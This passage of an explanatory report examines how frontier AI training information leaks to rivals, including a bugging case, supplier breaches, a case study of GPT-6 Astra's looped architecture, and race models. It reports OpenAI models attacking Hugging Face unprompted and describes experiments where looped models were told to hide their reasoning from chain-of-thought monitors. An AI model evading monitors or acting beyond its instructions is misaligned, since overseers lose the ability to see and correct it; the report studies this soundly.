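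Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes CNBC's account of a later court filing, in which prosecutors describe hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. They include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", and prosecutors say many contain "discussions of what may be trade secrets". If those dates are right, some of the recordings probably came from another device, since OpenAI says he planted the one behind the television only a few days before the company traced it to him. He may have been present at some of the conversations. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). These actions would put the information outside OpenAI's control,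 but they would not show that anyone else received it.

The alleged link to Saudi Arabia rests mainly on prosecutors' arguments that he might flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that they cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the royal family. He also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and prosecutors say the Saudi government booked the family's flights. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. A government might do that for any citizen in trouble abroad. The trip was planned before his arrest, so the ticket is harder to explain that way, but it doesn't show that he gave anyone a recording.

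Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case held on 19 October, but granted him release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports his remark that, for the moment, the case involved "no spy story". The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete. On 25 November they asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

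Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Prosecutors have not proven that he planted the recorder, or shown whom the recordings were for or whether anyone else heard them. A conviction wouldn't settle the last two points, because the charge concerns only the act of recording.

### Data and evaluation suppliers

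A company that sells training data to several developers learns something about each. If a developer orders five thousand tax law problems with detailed grading rules, the supplier can tell which skill the developer wants to improve and how it plans to reward the model for improving. The supplier usually doesn't learn whether the data helped, although a large repeat order suggests that it did. Firms that test unreleased models also learn that those models exist.

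Developers have taken this risk seriously enough to change suppliers. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for many of Meta's rivals, and hired Scale's chief executive. Google and OpenAI then moved to cut back or end their work with Scale, according to press reports. No evidence has emerged that Meta saw their data, but the two companies apparently didn't want to rely on a promise that it wouldn't.

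A breach at Mercor, another supplier, affected several developers at once. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade tasks for AI training, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 24 March 2026, attackers put code that steals passwords and keys into two releases of LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. A week later, Mercor confirmed to TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

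A group using the name Lapsus$ then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for sale. The group said the data included source code, database records and recorded interviews with contractors. Wired reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI was looking into whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and said its users' data was not affected.

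Mercor confirmed the breach, but most claims about how much data was stolen and what it contained come from the thieves, who had a reason to exaggerate. The public does not know how many of the developers' tasks, grading rules or project instructions the data included. If it did include them, a buyer could use them more directly than most leaked information. A rival that got ten thousand expert-written problems with grading rules could start training on them without paying the experts, whereas it would have to test a new training method first. The rival would still not know how much the problems had improved the original customer's model.

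Nobody has publicly identified a buyer or a developer that trained on the data. The breach shows that a developer can lose training-run information even if its own security doesn't fail and it never directly uses the program that the attackers altered.

### Cloud hosts that also build models

Several companies that rent chips to AI developers also compete with them. Anthropic trains models on chips from Amazon and Google, which both build their own models. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips, and the following month it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI has long used Microsoft's data centres, and in November 2025 it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok.

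Under these deals, a host that provides the chips for a training run sees much more of how its tenant trained the model than a host that only runs the finished model for customers.

Even a host that never looks at its tenant's data knows how many chips the tenant used and for how long, because it bills for them. To estimate training compute from hardware, the main figure it lacks is utilisation, which ranged from 34 to 49 percent in competing accounts of GPT-4. With that range and an exact bill, the highest estimate would be about 1.4 times the lowest. By comparison, the high end of Epoch AI's outside estimate for GPT-4.5 was 4.6 times the low end for chip-hours alone. The host may narrow its range further by measuring how much power the chips draw. Its main difficulty is telling the final run from the experiments around it, but a run that uses thousands of chips together for weeks is hard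 to mistake for a small test.

To learn which method worked, the host would have to read the tenant's code, data or logs. Contracts normally forbid this, and encryption can make it difficult. No public case shows a cloud company reading a tenant's material to help its own models.

Sometimes a host's contract gives it access to a developer's confidential information. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft published in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research, which the companies defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Those rights were to last until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Because OpenAI agreed to this sharing, it is not a leak. An outsider who found one of OpenAI's secret methods in a Microsoft model would have to rule out authorized sharing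 before suspecting theft.

### Files left open by mistake

In March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. The files were in the system staff use to prepare pages for the company's website, which made uploads public unless someone marked them private. Two security researchers examined the files, and Fortune reported the exposure on 26 March. Anthropic removed public access after Fortune contacted it, and blamed human error in setting up the system.

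Most of the files were ordinary website material, such as images. One was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. It described Mythos as the most powerful model Anthropic had built, placed it in a new class above the company's Opus models, and warned about its hacking abilities. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

The draft revealed that the model existed, that it was larger than Opus, and roughly what it could do, but not its parameter count, data or training method. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a rival that learned of the model from Fortune had twelve days' notice. That was too short for a new training run, though perhaps long enough to change a launch date or rewrite an announcement. Anyone who had found the files earlier would have had longer, and Anthropic has not said publicly whether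 anyone else downloaded them. There is no evidence that a rival changed its plans because of the leak, and any change from 7 April onwards could have been a response to the official announcement instead.

Five days after Fortune's report, Anthropic made another mistake by publishing a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines of source code. Copies spread quickly. The code showed how the tool directs a model and handles its work, which is useful to a company building a similar product, but not how Anthropic had trained the model.

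An earlier mistake at Scale AI exposed more about training. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that the company kept instructions for its contractors in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read thousands of pages about work for Google, Meta and xAI. Some of Google's documents, marked confidential, explained what Google thought was wrong with its Bard chatbot and how contractors should help fix it. A competitor could have learned this too, though, as with the Mythos files, there is no public sign that one did.

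### AI agents and the routes compared

An AI agent with access to a company's code, logs and messages may see more than most employees do, and could leak some of this information by mistake or because someone has manipulated the agent.

In the table, "confirmed" means that the owner acknowledged the exposure or a court established it, and "reported" means that the press described it without full confirmation. "Alleged" marks an accusation or a thief's own claim, and "possible" means that such information could leak by that route, but none of the cases above shows that it has. A rival may have used the information even where the last column is marked "missing", since it would have good reason to hide that.

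| Route | Existence and timing | Scale | What worked | What failed | Working detail | Evidence of a rival's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who change employer | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Alleged (xAI) | Missing; Meta's model improved after its hires, but for several possible reasons |
| Press and outside researchers | Reported (Orion) | Reported (GPT-4) | Reported (GPT-4) | Reported (Orion) | Reported (GPT-4) | Missing |
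| Spying | Possible | Possible | Reported (OpenAI forum) | Possible | Confirmed (Google) | Missing; the contents of the OpenAI recordings are not public |
| Data and evaluation suppliers | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Reported (Scale AI) | Alleged (Mercor); reported (Scale AI) | Missing; no buyer of Mercor's data identified |
| Cloud hosts that build models | Possible | Possible | Possible if the host can read the tenant's files | Possible if the host can read the tenant's files | Possible | Missing |
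| Files left open | Confirmed (Mythos) | Reported (Mythos, relative size only) | Possible | Reported (Scale AI) | Reported (Scale AI) | Missing |
| AI agents with internal access | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Missing |

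## Testing whether a leak changed a rival's model: GPT-6 Astra

No public evidence shows that a rival used any of the leaks described so far. A case from September 2026 is easier to examine, because the leak concerned one named technique and a competitor released a model with the same technique less than three months later. Much of the other evidence suggests that the competitor did not copy the technique, although the order of events makes copying look likely.

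The leak appeared on 1 September, when the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Citing internal information, it reported that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model used recurrent depth, and that the technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two days later. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), the company has still not categorically confirmed the design. But several OpenAI researchers came close to confirming it when they responded that the company had limited how far it used the technique, as reported in Fortune's *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026).

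### How recurrent depth works

In an ordinary language model, each layer runs once per token, adjusting a list of numbers and passing it to the next layer. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, some layers run several times per token with the same weights.

Suppose the firm that translates Italian recipes tries this with its twelve-layer model.

1. A token passes through the first two layers.
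2. It passes through the middle eight layers.
3. The output of those eight goes back into the first of them and passes through all eight again. The weights haven't changed, but the numbers going in have, so the second pass can build on the first.
4. The output passes through the last two layers, and the model chooses the next token.

The effective depth counts every time a layer runs:

effective depth = layers that run once + passes × looped layers = 4 + 2 × 8 = 20.

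The model computes like one with twenty layers but stores the weights of twelve. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (April 2026) compares models that all have this effective depth. The version with two passes has about 61 percent of the parameters of an ordinary twenty-layer model of the same width. This is slightly more than the 60 percent that twelve of twenty layers would give, because a small extra component feeds the earlier layers' output back in before each pass.

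Looping, or running the same layers more than once, saves storage but not computing. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026 that runs 22 layers twice. The Chinese version of his essay (机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*) explains that this takes about as much computation as 44 ordinary layers. It also takes as much memory for earlier tokens, because each pass produces its own record of them. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one record between the two passes, which halved the memory but made the model worse. A third pass improved the model, but not enough to justify the extra computing.

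The same formula gives the effective depth of real models, including Ouro, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and GLM-5.4, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released after the leak.

| Model | Layers that run once | Looped layers | Passes | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe model (invented) | 4 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| GLM-5.4 | 50 | 28 | 2 | 106 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |

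### Why it could hide reasoning

Some steps of reasoning depend on the results of earlier ones, so a model has to do them in order. Its depth limits how many it can do before it must produce a token. Suppose a calculation takes thirty such steps and each layer can do one. A model with an effective depth of twenty can't finish in time, so it writes an intermediate result in its chain of thought and reads it back when it works on the next token. A model with an effective depth of forty could do the whole calculation and write only the answer. Real layers don't correspond to steps this neatly, but extra depth does let a model do more before it writes.

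Developers read chains of thought, usually with the help of another model, to catch AI agents doing things they shouldn't. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. If a model did most of its reasoning between tokens, investigators would have much less evidence.

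### The alarm, and what OpenAI disclosed in reply

Safety researchers reacted to the report within a day or two. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if it was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Wildeford called the technique "potentially reckless". An article by 吕 (2026) in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, reported other reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought this might be the worst setback for AI safety so far. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, was extremely worried but didn't know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. He expected that many more loops would make monitoring impossible.

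Several experts told Kahn that they mainly feared OpenAI's decision would normalize the technique, and that competitors would copy it and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, wanted a law to stop developers from competing to lower their standards. But competitors can follow OpenAI's example only if they know about it, so the article that raised the alarm also helped make such copying possible.

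Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X on 2 September. He said he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said the computation depth of current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Computation depth is the longest chain of operations that a model must do in sequence, which in an ordinary transformer is roughly the number of layers. Pachocki agreed that monitoring chains of thought was fragile and might get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI promised extra monitoring for Astra, and Pachocki said the company would share more about the architecture later.

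The leak therefore led OpenAI to disclose something it had left out of Astra's system card. A competitor could combine Pachocki's ratio with the older GPT-4 leak, which put that model at 120 layers, and conclude that Astra's effective depth was at most about 240. Both figures are uncertain because OpenAI never confirmed the number of layers and may count depth differently. Still, a competitor could now rule out the possibility that looping helps Astra only with dozens of passes through a deep model. Pachocki's reply may have been more useful to a rival's engineers than the news that prompted it. OpenAI could have protected that information by not replying, but the safety complaint would then have gone unanswered.

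### Whether looping shortened Astra's reasoning

Competitors could see that Astra often wrote less reasoning than earlier models, which makes answers cheaper, and the article gave them an obvious explanation for the change. If that explanation was wrong, a rival that copied the technique because of it may not get the benefit it expected.

Raschka thinks the explanation is wrong because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs fewer reasoning tokens whatever its architecture. He compares two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol's reasoning is hidden. Raschka accepts that Astra is harder to monitor, since OpenAI's system card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", but he sees no evidence that looping was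 the cause.

Other developers' disclosures give his view some support. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind called monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its own strongest models. Neither company is known to use recurrent depth in these models. If monitoring is getting harder for every developer, the cause is more likely to be something all the models share, such as greater ability, than a design known from only one of them. But outsiders don't know the architecture of the other models either.

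The effect of looping itself is easier to measure in small open models. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used two Ouro models with an adjustable number of passes. In five of their eight tasks, they presented the correct answer in the question as the user's guess. In some runs they also told the model to hide anything that had influenced its answer. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed that the first model had relied on the guess.

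Some questions the model would have got right anyway, so the researchers didn't expect the monitor to flag every correct answer. They first estimated the smallest share of correct answers that the hint must have caused:

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

where p₁ is the share of correct answers with the hint and p₀ the share without it. The score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flagged, divided by R and capped at 1. For example, if a hint raises the success rate from 40 to 80 percent, it caused at least half of the successes. A monitor that flags 30 percent of them scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 percent.

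When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model to hide its use of the hint and doubled the passes from the usual four to eight, the score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic problems, from 40.8 to 23.6 percent in science, and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent in engineering. It stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were generally harder to monitor.

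The experiment supports Raschka's view that a looped design doesn't by itself make a model hard to monitor. It also weakens Pachocki's reassurance, because doubling the depth was enough to hide a good deal of reasoning on three tasks. But the models tested had at most a few billion parameters and ran more passes than their developers normally use, so the results may not apply to Astra.

*GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes a more direct comparison that Z.ai later ran for GLM-5.4, in which it trained looped and unlooped versions of a 30-billion-parameter model. The looped version used between 2 and about 15 percent fewer output tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai believes that some of the reasoning had moved into the loop. Maier finds this plausible but points out that the looped version also had about 10 percent more training compute,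 which could have reduced its token use by making it more capable. Either way the saving is modest, and a competitor that adopted looping mainly to get Astra's short answers might be disappointed.

### Five questions to ask about influence

To judge whether a leak changed a rival's model, an investigator can ask five questions.

1. Was the information new? If a published paper already contained it, the rival could have learned it there.
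2. Was there time? The rival must have been able to test the idea, train a model and release it after the leak.
3. Is there a specific match? The two models should share a detail that two independent teams would be unlikely to choose.
4. Is there a record of intent? Dated plans, messages, code or test results can show when the rival chose the method and why.
5. What would have happened anyway? The rival may have been heading the same way, or about to learn the same thing from someone else.

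A "no" to the question about time settles the matter if the investigator knows when the information first reached the rival. The other answers change the odds. The value of a match depends on how surprising it would be without the leak:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the match if the rival used the leak ÷ chance of the match if it didn't)

One odd detail shared by two models can be stronger evidence of a leak's use than a broad similarity. Suppose the recipe firm's settings leak, and an investigator starts with a 10 percent chance that a certain rival used them, or odds of 1 to 9. The rival's next model has twelve layers, like the firm's. A rival using the leak would certainly have chosen twelve, but perhaps half of all similar models have twelve anyway, so the match doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. The investigator then finds that both models drop every recipe longer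 than 700 words, a limit the firm picked arbitrarily and that one developer in fifty might choose independently. The odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 92 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two choices are independent.

### GLM-5.4: was the idea new, and was there time?

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November, 83 days after The Information's report. It was the company's first flagship model with a looped design, according to 罗's Beijing News story *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) describes OpenAI and Z.ai as betting on the same technical direction, one after the other.

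The method was not new. In 2018 the Universal Transformer paper proposed running the same layers repeatedly. In 2025 ByteDance published Ouro, and Google published Mixture-of-Recursions, which lets the number of passes vary from token to token. By 2026 papers on the subject were appearing often, and *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) cites several from March alone. Eleven weeks before the leak, *Looped World Models* (2026), from the Chinese start-up FaceMind, applied the idea to models that predict how an environment will change. In July, *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that its looped models beat ordinary ones with the same pretraining compute.

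Z.ai could even have found its approach to GLM-5.4 in a public paper. It continued training the finished GLM-5 base model with some of its layers looped. It chose this over training from scratch because earlier looped models trained from scratch had tended to fall behind ordinary ones with the same training budget. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) had published a recipe for such a conversion ten months before the leak, in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*. They gradually increased the number of passes through the looped layers during the extra training. The converted models did better at mathematics than the originals did after ordinary further training with the same compute.

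The report did add information about scale. The public Ouro and Nanbeige models had about three billion parameters or fewer, while GLM-5.4 has 750 billion. A developer reading the papers could reasonably have doubted that looping would still help in a model more than two hundred times as large. Learning that OpenAI had apparently used the method in its most important model would have reduced that doubt, much as the GPT-4 leak reduced doubts about mixtures of experts. If the leak influenced Z.ai at all, it probably made the company more confident in an idea it already knew.

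There was probably enough time to convert an existing model between 1 September and 23 November, although a company starting a new one would have struggled to train, test and release it in that period. The GLM-5 base model was available by February, when Z.ai described it in *GLM-5* (2026). In the 30-billion-parameter comparison, the looped version used about 10 percent more training compute in total. If the same share applied to the flagship and the base model had taken a hundred days to train, the extra work would have taken about ten days on the same chips.

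Besides training the model, Z.ai says it tested the loop at 1 billion, 4 billion, 30 billion and 750 billion parameters and had to solve several problems along the way. The numbers inside the model grew from one pass to the next, so the later layers received inputs unlike any they were trained on. Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of each pass the model keeps. It also reused most of what the first pass had stored, so that the second pass wouldn't double the memory needed for earlier tokens. Eighty-three days seems tight for all of this but not impossible, particularly if small tests had begun before the leak. The dates are therefore consistent with the leak having influenced the project, but they don't show that the leak started it.

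### Is there a match, or a record of intent?

Too little is publicly known about Astra's architecture to identify a specific match with GLM-5.4. Kahn reports that OpenAI looped only a portion of the model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4. Many published designs also do this, so the similarity is not distinctive. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, published in August 2026, describes the same arrangement, in which the opening and closing layers run once and a shared block between them repeats. Using two passes is not distinctive either, since Nanbeige's developers had already reported that two was the most efficient number.

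Even Z.ai's engineering problems had precedents in public work. Layers in a converted model receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, which *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), also from August, treats as a central difficulty. If Astra and GLM-5.4 both controlled the second pass with an unusual method found in no paper, that would be a much stronger sign of copying. Nobody outside OpenAI can look for such a method without more detail about Astra. OpenAI can compare its own design with Z.ai's description, and with the model itself if Z.ai releases the weights as planned.

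There is also no public record of Z.ai's intent. Z.ai described GLM-5.4 in a technical blog post. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026), a paper on the memory costs of looped models, cites that post and no technical report. Z.ai does not appear to have said when the work began. It gives a technical reason for the work, which is that some tasks, such as large software projects, need more computation per token rather than more stored knowledge. Z.ai could already have had that reason before September, or it could be a fair description of a project that managers approved because of the Astra news.

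### What would have happened anyway

Z.ai would probably have tried looping at some point without the leak, given how much its researchers could read about it. On 3 September, 吕 relayed reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar techniques. The title of The Information's follow-up newsletter, *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, also suggests a wider trend.

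Some of the information would also have come out when OpenAI launched Astra. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the range of tasks Astra can do without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Wang and colleagues cite a test by an outside researcher in which Astra solved complex reasoning problems without one. Specialists who knew the literature might well have guessed that OpenAI was using a loop, but they would have been less sure than they were after reading the report and Pachocki's reply.

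Another company released a looped model in the same week as Z.ai. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) notes that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token, on 20 November. Two unconnected companies releasing the same design within days suggests a common cause, but both could have drawn on the published papers, the leak and Astra's success, so the timing can't show which of these mattered. For the same reason, the two releases are consistent with the safety researchers' prediction that others would follow OpenAI, but don't confirm it.

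Z.ai almost certainly did not need the leak to learn how looping works. It is unclear whether the leak made the company readier to try it on a 750-billion-parameter model, but investigators could probably find out from Z.ai's internal records. Dated results from the 1-billion-parameter test would show whether the project existed before 1 September. The date managers approved the largest conversion would matter more, because the news about Astra was most relevant to that decision. If they approved it in August, the leak can't have caused it. If they approved it in mid-September, investigators would still need to know whether the managers were reacting to the leak, the launch of Astra or good results from their own smaller models.

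## Judging whether rivals' knowledge makes the race more dangerous

If Z.ai's records showed that it had used the leak about Astra, OpenAI would have lost part of its advantage, but the public wouldn't necessarily be worse off. When a rival learns the recipe firm's three working ideas, the firm loses its head start and cooks get a second good app. A leak can also do its owner little harm and still worry the public. Suppose a leaked message shows that a laboratory skipped a safety test to launch on time. Its competitors learn no new method, but some of them may skip the test too.

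The main argument that leaks endanger the public has three premises.

1. A leak shows a rival how close it is to the leader, or helps it get closer.
2. When developers are close, both cut safety work in order to win.
3. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely.

Developers do sometimes react quickly to news of a rival's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is evidence that such news can lead a developer to start a project sooner, but not that it leads the developer to cut safety work.

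Evidence that competition makes people take risks comes mostly from experiments with games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This only partly supports the argument that rivals' knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a developer that discovers it is behind has more reason to take risks, but one that catches up using stolen knowledge may have less. Companies may also behave differently from people playing a game.

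*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to learn how to control very powerful AI and would take money away from that research. Less safety work would plausibly make disaster more likely, but nobody knows by how much, so theorists assume a rate in their models.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI and ranges from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

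A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. The leader chooses a safety level s. To win, the laggard must make up the gap by choosing a level below s − Δ.
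2. If the laggard does this by the smallest possible margin, its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.
4. Undercutting therefore pays when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s being greater than Δ ÷ e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which undercutting doesn't pay:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity drops to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. The laggard then expects a payoff of 0.3 whether or not it undercuts the leader on safety.

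The formula supports, within limits, the claim that a closer race is more dangerous. If a leaked method halves the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. But any lead of 0.4 or more allows complete safety at that enmity, so a leak that cuts the lead from 0.8 to 0.5 doesn't change the risk.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. If each team knows only its own capability, it weighs the better chance of winning from cutting safety against the greater risk of disaster if it wins. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of s = c ÷ (1 + e), so strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway. If teams don't know their own capability either, both choose s = µ ÷ (2 × e). In both cases, the maximum safety level is again 1.

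The table gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have. The maximum capability, µ, shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The capability gap between the teams can be up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution when µ = 2, but only up to half of that gain when µ = 0.5.

| What teams know | Safety level of the winner | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 0.5, enmity 0.4 |
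|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ ÷ (2 × e) | 0% | 38% |
| Their own capability | c ÷ (1 + e) | 33% | 76% |
| Both capabilities | Δ ÷ e | 42% | 59% |

According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The column for µ = 2 fits that claim, but in the other column teams are safer when they know their rival's capability as well as their own than when they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception in the body of the paper, for cases where both µ and enmity are low, but leave it out of their conclusion. Their formulas show that it covers a wide range. At an enmity of 0.4, knowing both capabilities is safer for every µ below about 1.77, though at an enmity of 1 it is never safer.

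When each team knows only its own capability, the risky races are those between two weak teams. If the teams also know each other's capability, the risk comes from races between closely matched teams, however strong they are.

A leak usually gives one team information that the other doesn't know it has. None of these cases describes that, but the same rules allow a rough calculation. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.8, the laggard's is 0.6, and each team knows only its own capability. Each sets its safety level at half its capability, so they score 0.4 and 0.3. The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

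If the laggard now secretly learns the leader's capability, it can work out that a score just above 0.4 will win. It cuts its safety level to just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80 percent. A laggard with a capability of 0.3 could not use the same information, because it would lose even without precautions. If the leader learns the laggard's capability instead, it can raise its safety level to almost 0.5 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 50 percent.

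### Luck and hostility

In the model so far, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where d is how far a team's score is ahead of its rival's, and m is decisiveness, meaning how reliably a better score wins. With a score 0.2 higher, a team wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

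In this model, teams that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on m. In the main simulation, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. Even close rivals have little reason to cut corners if doing so barely improves their odds.

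Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a field is new and high when a technology improves on an existing one. Curves like the one Microsoft AI fitted make the results of large training runs fairly predictable, which suggests a high m. But the lead has changed so often in recent years that it is hard to say what winning means. If a developer that loses one round can lead the next, a small advantage is less decisive than it is in the models.

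Hostility can also reverse the effect of catching up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so a leak that helps it catch up would create a new danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model in which a larger gap between very hostile rivals means more risk. In that model, a leak that closed the gap could make the race safer, contrary to the formula Δ ÷ e.

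### Knowledge that closes the gap

A leaked method can shorten a lead even if nobody learns anything about who is ahead. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines this effect when developers publish their work. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their chips and data, so the race becomes tighter. The leader then finds it harder to pause or to accept a safety measure that makes its AI slower or less capable.

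Bostrom gives the example of safety work that takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with an eight-month lead can do that work and still launch first. If a leaked method saves its nearest rival three months, the developer has to choose between finishing the work and launching first.

This argument applies to training-run information as much as to weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that thefts less ambitious than stealing the weights may still erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. The argument applies less well to a rival that is short of chips.

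Some of Bostrom's conclusions about publication don't apply to theft. He says one possible benefit of openness is that a small group would be less likely to control advanced AI. That benefit depends on many developers getting the knowledge, and a theft may help only one. Most of the harm remains, because one close rival is enough to take away the leader's time for safety work.

Two economic models from 2026 also give mixed results. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving firms more resources always brings very powerful AI sooner, but whether it makes that AI more or less likely to be catastrophic depends on the size of the market. A leaked method is a little like extra resources, because it frees compute that the rival would have spent on experiments. It should therefore bring the danger sooner but may not increase it.

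*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to launch too early when their technologies are similar, and copying makes technologies more similar. But the paper also describes firms that hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### A leaked safety finding

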